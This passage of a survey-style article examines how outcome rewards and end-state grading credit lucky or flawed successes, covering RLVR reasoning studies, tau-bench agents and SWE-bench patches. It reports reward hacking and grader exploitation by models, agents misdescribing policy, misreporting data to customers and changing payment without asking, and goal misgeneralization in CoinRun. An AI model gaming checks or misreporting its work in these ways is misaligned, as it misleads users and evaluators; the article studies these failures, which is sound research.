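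Jia and colleagues measured only whether a model's written reasoning agrees with its final answer. Their judge works out what conclusion the reasoning implies and compares it with the answer given, so a bad argument passes as long as it leads to that answer. Disagreement between the two increased in their model, and a model can disagree with its own reasoning and still answer correctly only if it doesn't need the written reasoning to find the answer.

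If a model can answer equally well without relying on its written reasoning, *α* and *β* in Wen and colleagues' theorem are nearly equal, and the reward hardly selects for sound reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests that this is common. Across a collection of reasoning tasks, RLVR did not generally make the written reasoning matter more to the answer, and models could solve many of the tasks without writing any. The exceptions were tasks on which training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. The theorem's assumption can also fail on particular questions. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes questions on which the reasoning behind correct answers stayed poor throughout training.

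Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 points during training. Its accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted mistakes in its solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at every point, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so training had not made the mistakes easier to detect. However, the same method found a large change at the final answer.

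Their result fits the idea that the reward acts mainly on the answer, but the evidence is limited. The accuracy gain was small, and a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. Their earliest measurement also came after 200 training steps, whereas Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve within 20.

The theorem and the criticisms are therefore largely compatible. Training on final answers favours sound reasoning when it makes a right answer more likely, but does little to remove flaws that don't make right answers less likely on the training questions. Whether the share of flawed reasoning falls in practice depends on the questions as well as the reward.

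### A penalty that grows with ability

Ding and colleagues' remedy, Flawed-Aware Policy Optimization (FAPO), keeps the early benefit of lucky answers. A sound correct response gets a reward of 1, a flawed correct response gets 0 and a wrong one gets −1. The average reward is the share of sound correct responses minus the share of wrong ones. While wrong responses outnumber sound ones, the average is below 0, so a flawed correct response scores above average and becomes more likely. Once sound responses outnumber wrong ones, it scores below average and becomes less likely. In the worked example, the lucky heuristic would still grow at first, but less than half as fast.

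With a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. An AI judge, and then people working from samples of 20, checked how many correct answers were flawed:

| Test | AI judge, ordinary training | AI judge, FAPO | People, ordinary training | People, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% | 7.1% | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
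| AIME 2025 | 10.9% | 1.7% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% | 42.0% | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The AI judge's figures in the table need some caution because the judge, Qwen3-32B, also influenced the training. A smaller model detected flaws during training, and it had learned to do so from Qwen3-32B's labels. The trained model may therefore have partly learned to avoid what Qwen3-32B labels as flawed. The people's verdicts don't have this problem and also show a fall, from 15 to 9 in 60, but that could easily be chance.

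### Rewarding the steps

Before RLVR became popular, Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared rewards for steps with rewards for final answers on mathematical word problems, and Lightman and colleagues (2023) also compared the two. According to Ye and colleagues, the 2023 study found that a model trained to score each step was much better than one trained to score final answers, especially at picking the best of many solutions. The step scorer needed people to label individual steps. Picking a solution is also an easier test of a scorer than using it to train a model, because the model that wrote the solutions cannot adapt to the scores.

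Interest in step scores then declined. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the decline to the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Its developers relied on rewards for final answers and reported that step scorers were vulnerable to reward hacking.

Later experiments show how models can exploit rewards for their reasoning steps. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, which produced the unexplained jumps the researchers wanted to remove. Ye and colleagues tried adding the average step score to the reward for the answer. Their model learned to pad its solutions with repetitive steps that scored well, and its average accuracy on five tests was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for a model trained on answers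 alone.

He and colleagues try to block the padding by merging consecutive correct steps into one unit, so that repeating a good step earns nothing extra. They also multiply the step rewards by the model's current success rate on the question, so on a hard question the reward comes almost entirely from the final answer. Step rewards matter more as the model improves, much as in FAPO. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 6.67 percentage points on AIME 2024 after training on 1,070 problems, equivalent to only two of the test's 30 problems.

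### Filtering and ranking correct responses

Ye and colleagues use step scores only to choose which responses the model learns from. Their method generates more responses than it needs, ranks the correct ones by their average step score and drops the lowest-scoring ones. In their check of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, dropping the lower-scoring half of the correct responses removed 66% of those with flawed reasoning.

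Dropping half the correct responses at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones, so the filter is better than chance but not very precise. It would lower the flawed share of the correct responses from 26% to about 18%, but would also discard about 44% of the sound ones. After training, 6% of the model's correct test answers were flawed, compared with 8% without the filter. Its average accuracy rose from 49.9% to 51.7%. The filter seems to help a little without causing the padding, which is probably its main advantage over step rewards.

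Jia and colleagues instead have an AI judge rank all the correct responses to a question together. Each response gets one point for every correct response ranked below it and half a point for every tie, and its score is that total divided by the number of other correct responses. The trainer subtracts the average score and adds the result to the usual reward of 1. If one response ranks first, two tie in the middle and one ranks last, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A wrong response still gets 0, so correct responses always get a higher reward than wrong ones.

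With this reward, 54.7% of answers were both correct and supported by their reasoning, compared with 47.4% for ordinary training and 52.3% when each response was scored separately. Ranking also gave steadier rewards, with 38% lower variance than separate scoring when the judging was repeated. However, the judge used in training receives only text, so it cannot check whether the model has described the image correctly. If the model misreads a diagram but reasons coherently from the mistake, its response could rank first.

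The ranking compares correct responses only with each other. If all of them reached the right answer by luck, the best-written one still gets the highest reward. Mang and colleagues' rubrics would avoid this weakness because they mark each solution against fixed requirements.

### Making lucky answers harder to get

All these remedies require someone or something to judge the reasoning. A designer can instead change the questions so that bad reasoning leads to the right answer less often. In the worked example, if the heuristic's success rate were 10% instead of 30%, the average success rate would be 11%. The heuristic would then be below average, and its use would decline from the first update.

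Multiple-choice questions are an obvious place to try this, and they had by far the highest flawed share in FAPO's results. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) had an AI model propose new wrong options for medical questions and measured how often the model in training chose each one. A new option replaced the least-chosen existing wrong option if the model chose it more often. After seven rounds, the share of responses with a correct answer but flawed reasoning had fallen from 26% to 11%.

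Models trained on the improved questions were also more accurate than models trained on the originals. Average accuracy on five medical tests was 42.6% rather than 40.9% for one model, and 51.9% rather than 49.5% for another. Guo and colleagues did not report how sound the models' reasoning was after training, so the higher accuracy is only indirect evidence about it.

How tempting the wrong options are can matter even when there is only one. Guo and colleagues cut questions down to two options, so a guess had a 50% chance of being right. A model trained with the least tempting wrong option scored 39.9% on a ten-option test, compared with 47.0% when it was trained with the most tempting one. With the easier version, the model also began to write shorter responses, as if the questions required less reasoning.

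In 35,000 rounds of generating wrong answers, 652 of the proposed options meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" where the answer was vitamin B1. A separate check caught these. Without it, the trainer would have penalised correct reasoning.

### Who decides what is flawed

Most of the figures on flawed reasoning come from AI judges. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model, although they had it check each solution several times and reviewed some of the hardest cases by hand. Taşaltı and colleagues found that such judges' assessments barely change when a number in the middle of a solution is altered. If a lenient judge more readily accepts a trained model's solutions because they are longer and tidier, part of the reported improvement in reasoning will be an improvement in style.

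A strict judge causes the opposite error. Ding and colleagues noticed that several models flagged trivial issues, such as an unsimplified fraction. If a judge flags a fixed share of sound solutions, the measured flaw rate cannot fall below that share, however good the reasoning becomes. On a set of labelled solutions, about 15% of the flags from Qwen3-32B were false alarms, so strictness probably explains only part of the steady 30%.

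The trained models are also small by current standards, mostly between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and many belong to the Qwen family. A stronger model would use sound reasoning more often at the start, and its average success rate might already be above that of any heuristic. In the worked example, if 40% of responses initially used sound reasoning, the average would exceed 36% and the heuristic would never become more common. But developers have little reason to train a model on questions it already answers well. On questions near the limit of its ability, a leading model may be in much the same position as a small model on school mathematics, though no experiment here tests that.

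A developer cannot tell from rising reward whether training is strengthening flawed reasoning. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that when a checker accepts some wrong responses, what the trainer observes is in general not enough to detect them, and that reward can rise while correctness falls. Lucky derivations pose the same difficulty, because a reward based only on the final answer is the same for flawed and sound reasoning. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the responses by other means and using the results to correct the updates. In their experiments, auditing only part of the responses reduced the accepted errors and increased the correct responses.

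## Service and coding agents that reach the right end state

An agent that changes bookings or edits code leaves behind a changed database or codebase, so evaluators usually grade that. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of this kind. A language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent under test talks to the customer, uses software tools to look things up and make changes, and must follow a written company policy. At the end, a program compares the database with the one an annotator expects. In some tasks, the program also checks the agent's messages for certain text.

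*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that this check captures both whether the agent understood the task and whether it took the right actions. Yao and colleagues were more cautious and accepted that an agent could pass it without doing everything properly.

### An agent that does nothing

Some customers ask for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the expected database is the same as the starting one. An agent that checks the ticket and refuses will pass, but so will an agent that refuses for a wrong reason, looks up the wrong ticket, or never replies.

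Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that the silent agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench came out, passed 35% of the airline tasks. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader checks for text copied from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass those too.

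The silent agent has no theory of the policy, yet it passes these tasks every time. Passing one is therefore no evidence that an agent understands the policy better than the silent agent does.

The tasks are still useful, because an agent that grants every request fails them. A designer could pair each forbidden request with a very similar request that the policy allows, and give credit only to an agent that handles both correctly. The silent agent and the agent that grants every request would then both score zero.

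### Changes made without checking

An agent can also make the right change without checking whether the policy allows it. The airline's policy lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. Suppose an agent cancels a ticket without checking the booking time. If the customer bought it that morning, the database ends up correct and the agent passes by luck.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) counts such near misses. In runs that passed, a plain agent skipped a required lookup before 25.4% of its changes to the airline database and 47.6% of its changes to the retail database. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) cites another study of the airline tasks that reported hidden policy violations in 8% to 17% of changes. The rate probably depends on the model and on which lookups the researchers require.

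Adding a second model to check the agent's actions does not reliably solve the problem. In the *PolicyGuide* comparison, an agent using the checker from *PolicyGuard* (2026) had near misses in 32.5% of changes on the airline tasks, more than the plain agent. A checker can also rely on a wrong theory of the policy. One version of PolicyGuard used a checklist written by GPT-5.4 that gave some customers three free bags instead of the four in the policy.

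Im tried a similar check before each change and found no significant drop in forbidden changes. The checking model saw only a shortened record of the conversation. In the cases Im traced, the shortened record omitted details such as the order's status or the customer's authentication, and the checking model rejected valid requests.

### Corrupt success

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, use the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the right end state through a violation. They had three models attempt each τ-bench task four times. GPT-5 then judged the transcripts, with the policy and the expected outcome in front of it. To keep its pass, a run had to satisfy six more conditions:

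- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- It described the policy correctly.
- It reported data from its tools correctly.
- It did what it told the customer it was doing.
- It respected the customer's wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions.

Many of the reported successes failed at least one condition:

| Model | Tasks | Reported success | Success with all six conditions | Reported successes disqualified |
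|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral looks better than Kimi until the extra conditions apply, and then it looks worse.

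Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 airline runs whose pass the judge had revoked, and agreed with the judge on 124. By their reading, then, the judge raised few false alarms, but the review didn't measure how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and may have judged them more leniently.

### Wrong theories, carelessness and disputable labels

The six conditions classify violations by what went wrong, not why. Some violations do seem to come from a wrong theory of the policy. Kimi told a customer about a free 48-hour cancellation window that does not exist. Mistral told another customer that travel insurance would cover a missed meeting, although it covers only health and weather.

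The clearest case is Kimi's theory that a travel certificate can be used when changing a flight. In two tasks, Kimi offered this option and the customer chose it, but the booking system rejected the certificate. Kimi then switched to the customer's gift card without asking. The expected database also had the gift card, so both runs got full marks. The rejection stopped the mistaken action, but a new run can start from the same theory. The mistake appeared in two tasks, so it is probably more than a slip.

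The agents misdescribed the policy in 58 of the 131 disqualified airline runs: 11 of GPT-5's 32, 22 of Kimi's 36 and 25 of Mistral's 63. This is the closest thing to a count of wrong theories, but it is rough. Some of these errors may be careless wording, since the agents had the policy in their instructions, and an agent can have a wrong theory that it never mentions. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method examines behaviour and cannot detect bad reasoning that leads to correct behaviour.

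Other violations look like carelessness. Kimi looked up a flight that leaves at 11 PM and told the customer it leaves at 5 PM. Mistral quoted $69 for an upgrade without looking up the price, got the customer's agreement, and charged $209. GPT-5 found that a customer who claimed to be a Gold member had a regular membership, but still described the customer as Gold when it passed the case to a human.

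An agent can also be wrong about the facts of the case. A customer asked Kimi to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. Kimi picked a trip from Newark to Orlando instead, saw that the customer had already flown part of it, and transferred the customer to a human. The right trip couldn't be cancelled either, so the database ended in the expected state and Kimi passed.

Some labels are open to dispute. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the policy does not let the agent cancel. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking instead, with accurate prices. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. The judge marked this as a failure to do what GPT-5 had promised. Cao and colleagues blame the simulator for the missed booking, although they also fault GPT-5 for trying to transfer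 a customer who had refused a transfer. If GPT-5 had made the booking, it would have failed the task, because the expected database contains no new booking.

Mistral faced the same customer, agreed to cancel the ticket, which the policy forbids, and promised a $100 certificate. This conversation also ended before the agent could act, so the end-state check gave Mistral full marks too, even though the two agents interpreted the policy in opposite ways.

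### What pass^k catches and what it misses

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k as a measure of reliability. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of success on each attempt, its pass^4, the chance of four successes in a row, is:

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

In practice, an evaluator runs a task *n* times and counts *c* successes. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give the standard estimate for one task, where C again counts combinations:

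pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for all tasks. For a task with seven successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 35/210, or about 17%. Raising the observed 70% to the fourth power gives 24%, but with so few attempts this method gives too high an estimate on average.

Here is how the score changes with the number of attempts for three agents:

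| Attempts, all of which must succeed | 70% chance on every task | Always passes 70% of tasks, never the rest | Does nothing (airline tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 38% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% | 38% |
| 4 | 24% | 70% | 38% |
| 8 | 6% | 70% | 38% |

The first two agents have the same average success rate, but pass^k shows that only the second is reliable. Among real agents, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of its airline attempts and had a pass^4 of 44%. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, its pass^4 would have been about 13%, so its successes must be concentrated in certain tasks.

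But pass^k doesn't show why an agent succeeds consistently. When k is 3 or more, the agent that does nothing scores higher than the agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

An agent with a wrong theory can be just as consistent. Suppose an agent believes it can never cancel a basic economy ticket. The real policy allows this if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or insurance covers the reason. The customer with the family emergency met none of these conditions, so the agent would correctly refuse every time and score a pass^4 of 100% on that task. A customer who had bought a basic economy ticket an hour earlier would expose the mistake on the first attempt.

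Cao and colleagues also calculated pass^4 with their six conditions. GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 24% on the retail tasks and from 44% to 18% on the airline tasks, and neither of the other models scored above 6% on either set. To pass, an agent has to avoid every kind of violation four times in a row, so these figures include failures from consistently wrong theories as well as from occasional slips.

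### When the answer key is wrong

End-state scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should routinely study agents' traces, a practice they call log analysis, much as ARC Prize did with its game replays. They examined 13 models on the airline tasks, starting with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two AI judges looked for faults in the tasks, and people checked each reported fault.

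They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions conflict with the policy. For example, in one of these the agent is supposed to cancel a basic economy ticket that meets none of the conditions for cancellation, so an agent that follows the policy fails. Another eight have ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight have errors in the database or the grading.

Without the faulty tasks, the models' average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the faulty tasks. Some of the increase was inevitable, because the search began with tasks that agents tended to fail. Kirgis and colleagues also told the AI judges to skip every run that had passed, so they could find only faults that lower scores. A similar search of the passing runs might reduce the 40.0% average.

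Reviewers do not fully agree on which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon flagged 24, 20 of which are also among the 25. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* likewise warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults and offers a version with the other 26.

Even on the sound tasks, models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter. In 13 of these tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. If an airline's customers learned to push, the airline would see a much larger difference between the two models than their scores suggest.

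### Patches that pass the tests

In coding, the end state is a changed program, which the grader tests. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real problems reported in open-source software. As Epoch AI describes it, the agent gets the code and the problem report and writes a patch. The grader then runs one set of tests that failed before the real fix and another set that should pass before and after it.

A patch based on a wrong theory of a bug can pass such tests. Suppose a program crashes on any file without a header, and someone reports a crash on an empty file. An agent that thinks emptiness is the problem makes the program skip empty files. The patch passes if the test uses an empty file, but the program still crashes on a file that has text and no header.

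Zhu and colleagues cite a re-examination in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct patch. They report that such errors made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

The software's maintainers reject far more. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 problems. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, without knowing which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

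Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR treats 68% as a score of 100%. If maintainers would accept a model's patches for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the test scores, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

Not all of these patches were lucky successes. The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, and a poorly written patch may come from a sound theory of the bug. The maintainers also didn't see the agents' traces, so their reviews can't show whether a faulty patch came from a wrong theory or a slip.

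The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, unlike most human developers, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. Stronger models have also appeared since. Tests can also reject valid fixes because, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out, developers often write a test to check one particular fix. METR saw little of this. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems.

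### What it costs to read the traces

Reading a trace can be much cheaper than producing one. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists costs from about $11 to $180 for running one model through the 50 airline tasks, or roughly 20 cents to $3.60 per task. Im gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, the policy and had it judge 2,160 conversations from a later version of τ-bench for $5.10, or about a quarter of a cent per conversation.

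But the cheap judge missed the most serious errors. In 11 of the 120 conversations that two people had labelled, the agent made a change that the policy forbids. The judge passed all 11, while the ordinary end-state check failed them all. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of them when it wasn't shown the policy. With the policy it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people considered entirely correct. Cao and colleagues counted far fewer false alarms from their judge, perhaps because it could also see the expected outcome. An AI judge therefore seems more useful alongside the end-state check than in place of it.

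People also find it hard to judge whether an agent has followed the policy. Im's two annotators agreed in only 65% of the conversations. After they met to settle the criteria, they agreed in 74%, but their agreement corrected for chance hardly improved (Cohen's kappa was about 0.3 both times). Such low agreement is a reason to treat any precise rate of policy violations with caution, including the rates of corrupt success.

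Reading traces from long tasks can also be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that an evaluator with a fixed budget might do better to run more tasks than to pay a leading model to read million-token traces several times. They reply that an evaluator learns more from reading a few traces closely than from extra runs. This is certainly true when the extra runs only repeat the same tasks.

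An evaluator can also save money by choosing which traces to read. A simple program can pick out the passing runs in which the system rejected one of the agent's actions, a check that would have found both of Kimi's certificate mistakes. It can also pick out changes the agent made without the required lookup, and passing runs on tasks where doing nothing is enough to pass.

### "A win is a win"

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark should predict how an agent will behave in use, not just record that it succeeded once. They call the objection a user may raise, that only the result matters, the "a win is a win" principle.

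Many corrupt successes are also bad results by the customer's standards. The customer who expects to leave at 5 PM will wait six hours at the airport, although the booking is correct, and the customer who agreed to pay $69 has paid $209. Even someone who cares only about results, and not about the agent's reasoning, should want a benchmark to count these as failures.

The objection is stronger when an agent cancels a ticket without checking whether the rules allow it, and they do. The customer gets the right result and has no reason to care how. The airline does have a reason, because the same agent will also cancel the next customer's ticket without checking.

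## CoinRun, a boat race and random rewards

The airline agents had finished training before they took these tests. When an agent is still being trained with rewards, a gap between the score and the intended skill can affect what it learns. Researchers have seen this in a platform game, in a boat race and in language models trained on mathematics, though only the platform game closely resembles a lucky success.

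### An agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle new levels, so a program can generate as many levels as researchers want.

CoinRun's levels vary a lot, but the coin is always at the end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

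The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles. An agent that had only memorised sequences of moves would have got stuck or died. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

A "goal" in this sense is a description of behaviour, and more than one description may fit. The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall that had always been next to the coin. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

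The agent also has a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come. This estimate was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. So the part of the agent that chose the moves and the part that predicted the reward had learned different substitutes for the coin.

### Coins collected by accident

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the CoinRun experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, so in most of its successes the trained agent could have run into the coin by chance. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay behind it.

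These collisions are lucky successes. Someone who watched a single test level would probably see the agent collect the coin and might conclude that it was seeking the coin. If a coin-seeking agent always gets the coin, one success multiplies the odds that the agent is seeking it by only about 1.7. Ten levels are much more informative, because an agent with a 59% chance on each would get all ten coins only 0.5% of the time.

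On the training levels, by contrast, running right worked whenever the agent survived. Those levels tested the agent's jumping 100,000 times but never tested whether it was pursuing the coin. They are like the man's daily glance at a stopped clock at half past four, except that each success also earned the agent a reward.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin on the test levels. Placing it at random in a larger share of the training levels helped more.

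A rough calculation shows how small the difference in reward may have been. If an agent that runs right gets the coin in 59% of the altered levels, it misses the coin in the other 41%. Altered levels were 2% of the total, so it misses the coin in about 0.8% of all levels, and an agent that seeks the coin would do less than one percentage point better. Since training strengthens whatever succeeds more often than average, this was apparently enough to favour the coin over 200 million steps. Without altered levels, there would have been no difference in reward, and no amount of further training would have favoured the coin.

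*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another replication, in which spreading the coins over just the rightmost 20% of the training levels was enough to teach the agent to find them anywhere.

A little variation isn't always enough, though. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading there still brought it close to the cheese.

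Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the training levels with new ones for which it received no reward, and produced two candidate goals: getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at an example of each and chose between them. With that choice and some further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without it, an agent that pursued both goals got the coin in 65.42%. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. But the approach is sensible, because once someone has found a case where the two goals differ, a person can identify the right one with a single answer.

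### The boat that never finished

CoastRunners is a computer game in which players race boats around a course. They earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting ahead. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent that learned to play the game for points. It found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly without finishing the race. On average it scored about 20% more than human players.

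This score wasn't luck, because the agent could earn it again in the next race. If the agent had a theory that circling earns points, the theory was right. The designers were working from a wrong theory, that a boat with a high score must be racing well. This is reward hacking because the agent did what the score measured instead of what the designers wanted.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish the boat race from CoinRun by the reward. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly once the situation changes, so the designers can find the problem by moving the coin and measuring the score again. The boat's score stays high, and counting points in more races would only make the agent look better. To find the problem, someone has to watch the race or separately measure whether the boat finishes.

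The remedies differ for the same reason. More varied courses would probably not have helped the boat much, since any course with a good place to circle would reward circling. The boat race's designers needed to change what earns points, whereas CoinRun already rewarded the right thing.

### Reward hacking in recent models

METR reported in 2025 that recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes exploited bugs in its scoring code instead of doing the task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, gives newer figures. In one of these studies, 13 frontier models used software tools to carry out tasks, and scripts graded the results. The models exploited the graders at rates from 0% to 22.3%, depending on the model.

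The survey also reports a weakness in the tests themselves. An automated attacker allowed repeated attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a single attempt, it found one for 18.4%. An agent in training could learn to look for such patches.

Training is more likely to teach a model to exploit a loophole when the loophole is easy to use. Gupta and Joshi describe results from Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. When the checker wrongly accepted any response that contained the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The model did not exploit a loophole that worked only half the time. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve responses that opened with a stock phrase, and by the end of training 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought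 Process:".

One case in the survey is close to lucky success. A benchmark asked models to find a logical rule that sorts examples into classes, but its checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained with RLVR listed the labels instead of finding a rule. Every label was correct, as with a lucky success, but the model's method would work whenever the checker had this gap.

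### Mathematics scores that rose with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards with little or no connection to the right answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model that specialises in mathematics, using GRPO. Before training, it got 49.4% of the questions right on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. These were the gains with different rewards:

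| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: each response had a 50% chance of a reward | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. OLMo and Llama models mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random rewards. Even for Qwen, the effect was weaker on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. There, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

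With random rewards, the rewarded and unrewarded responses included the same share of correct ones. GRPO makes rewarded responses more likely and unrewarded ones less likely, so its effects on correct responses cancel on average. Rewarding responses that happened to be correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards helped.

Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how much one update can change the probability of each piece of text. The limit is proportional to the existing probability, so with a 20% limit, a word with a probability of 60% can gain 12 percentage points, while a word at 5% can gain only one. They argue that this makes random updates favour whatever the model already tends to do. With clipping turned off, random rewards did not reliably improve performance, although some runs still improved by chance.

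Before training with random rewards, this model already used its more accurate approach most of the time. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. The training raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each approach had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points to its overall accuracy, a little under half of the gain.

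An experiment without training supports this part of the explanation. Shao and colleagues made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.0 points, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct lost 21.6. So strengthening a habit can raise or lower a score, depending on the model. The random rewards were as unrelated to the model's responses as the food was to the movements of Skinner's pigeons.

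### Had the model seen the questions?

Some of the test questions were probably in the model's training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and let them continue:

| | Completed the question word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
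| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, newer questions | 0.0% | 2.0% |

A model that can finish more than half of the questions word for word has almost certainly seen them before. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

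In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the model to find out why it would have had the answers in memory but not given them before training. They copied internal activity from the trained model into the original one, layer by layer, and found that activity from the middle layers reproduced much of the accuracy gained in training. They could also strengthen or weaken the recall of memorised answers by turning certain neurons up or down. They found no such pattern in Llama. In their account, training with meaningless rewards made the Qwen model more likely to use what it remembered.

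The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. The Spurious Rewards team report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results and found discrepancies. Wu and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent gain came from the model getting used to the test's format.

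### Memory is not the whole explanation

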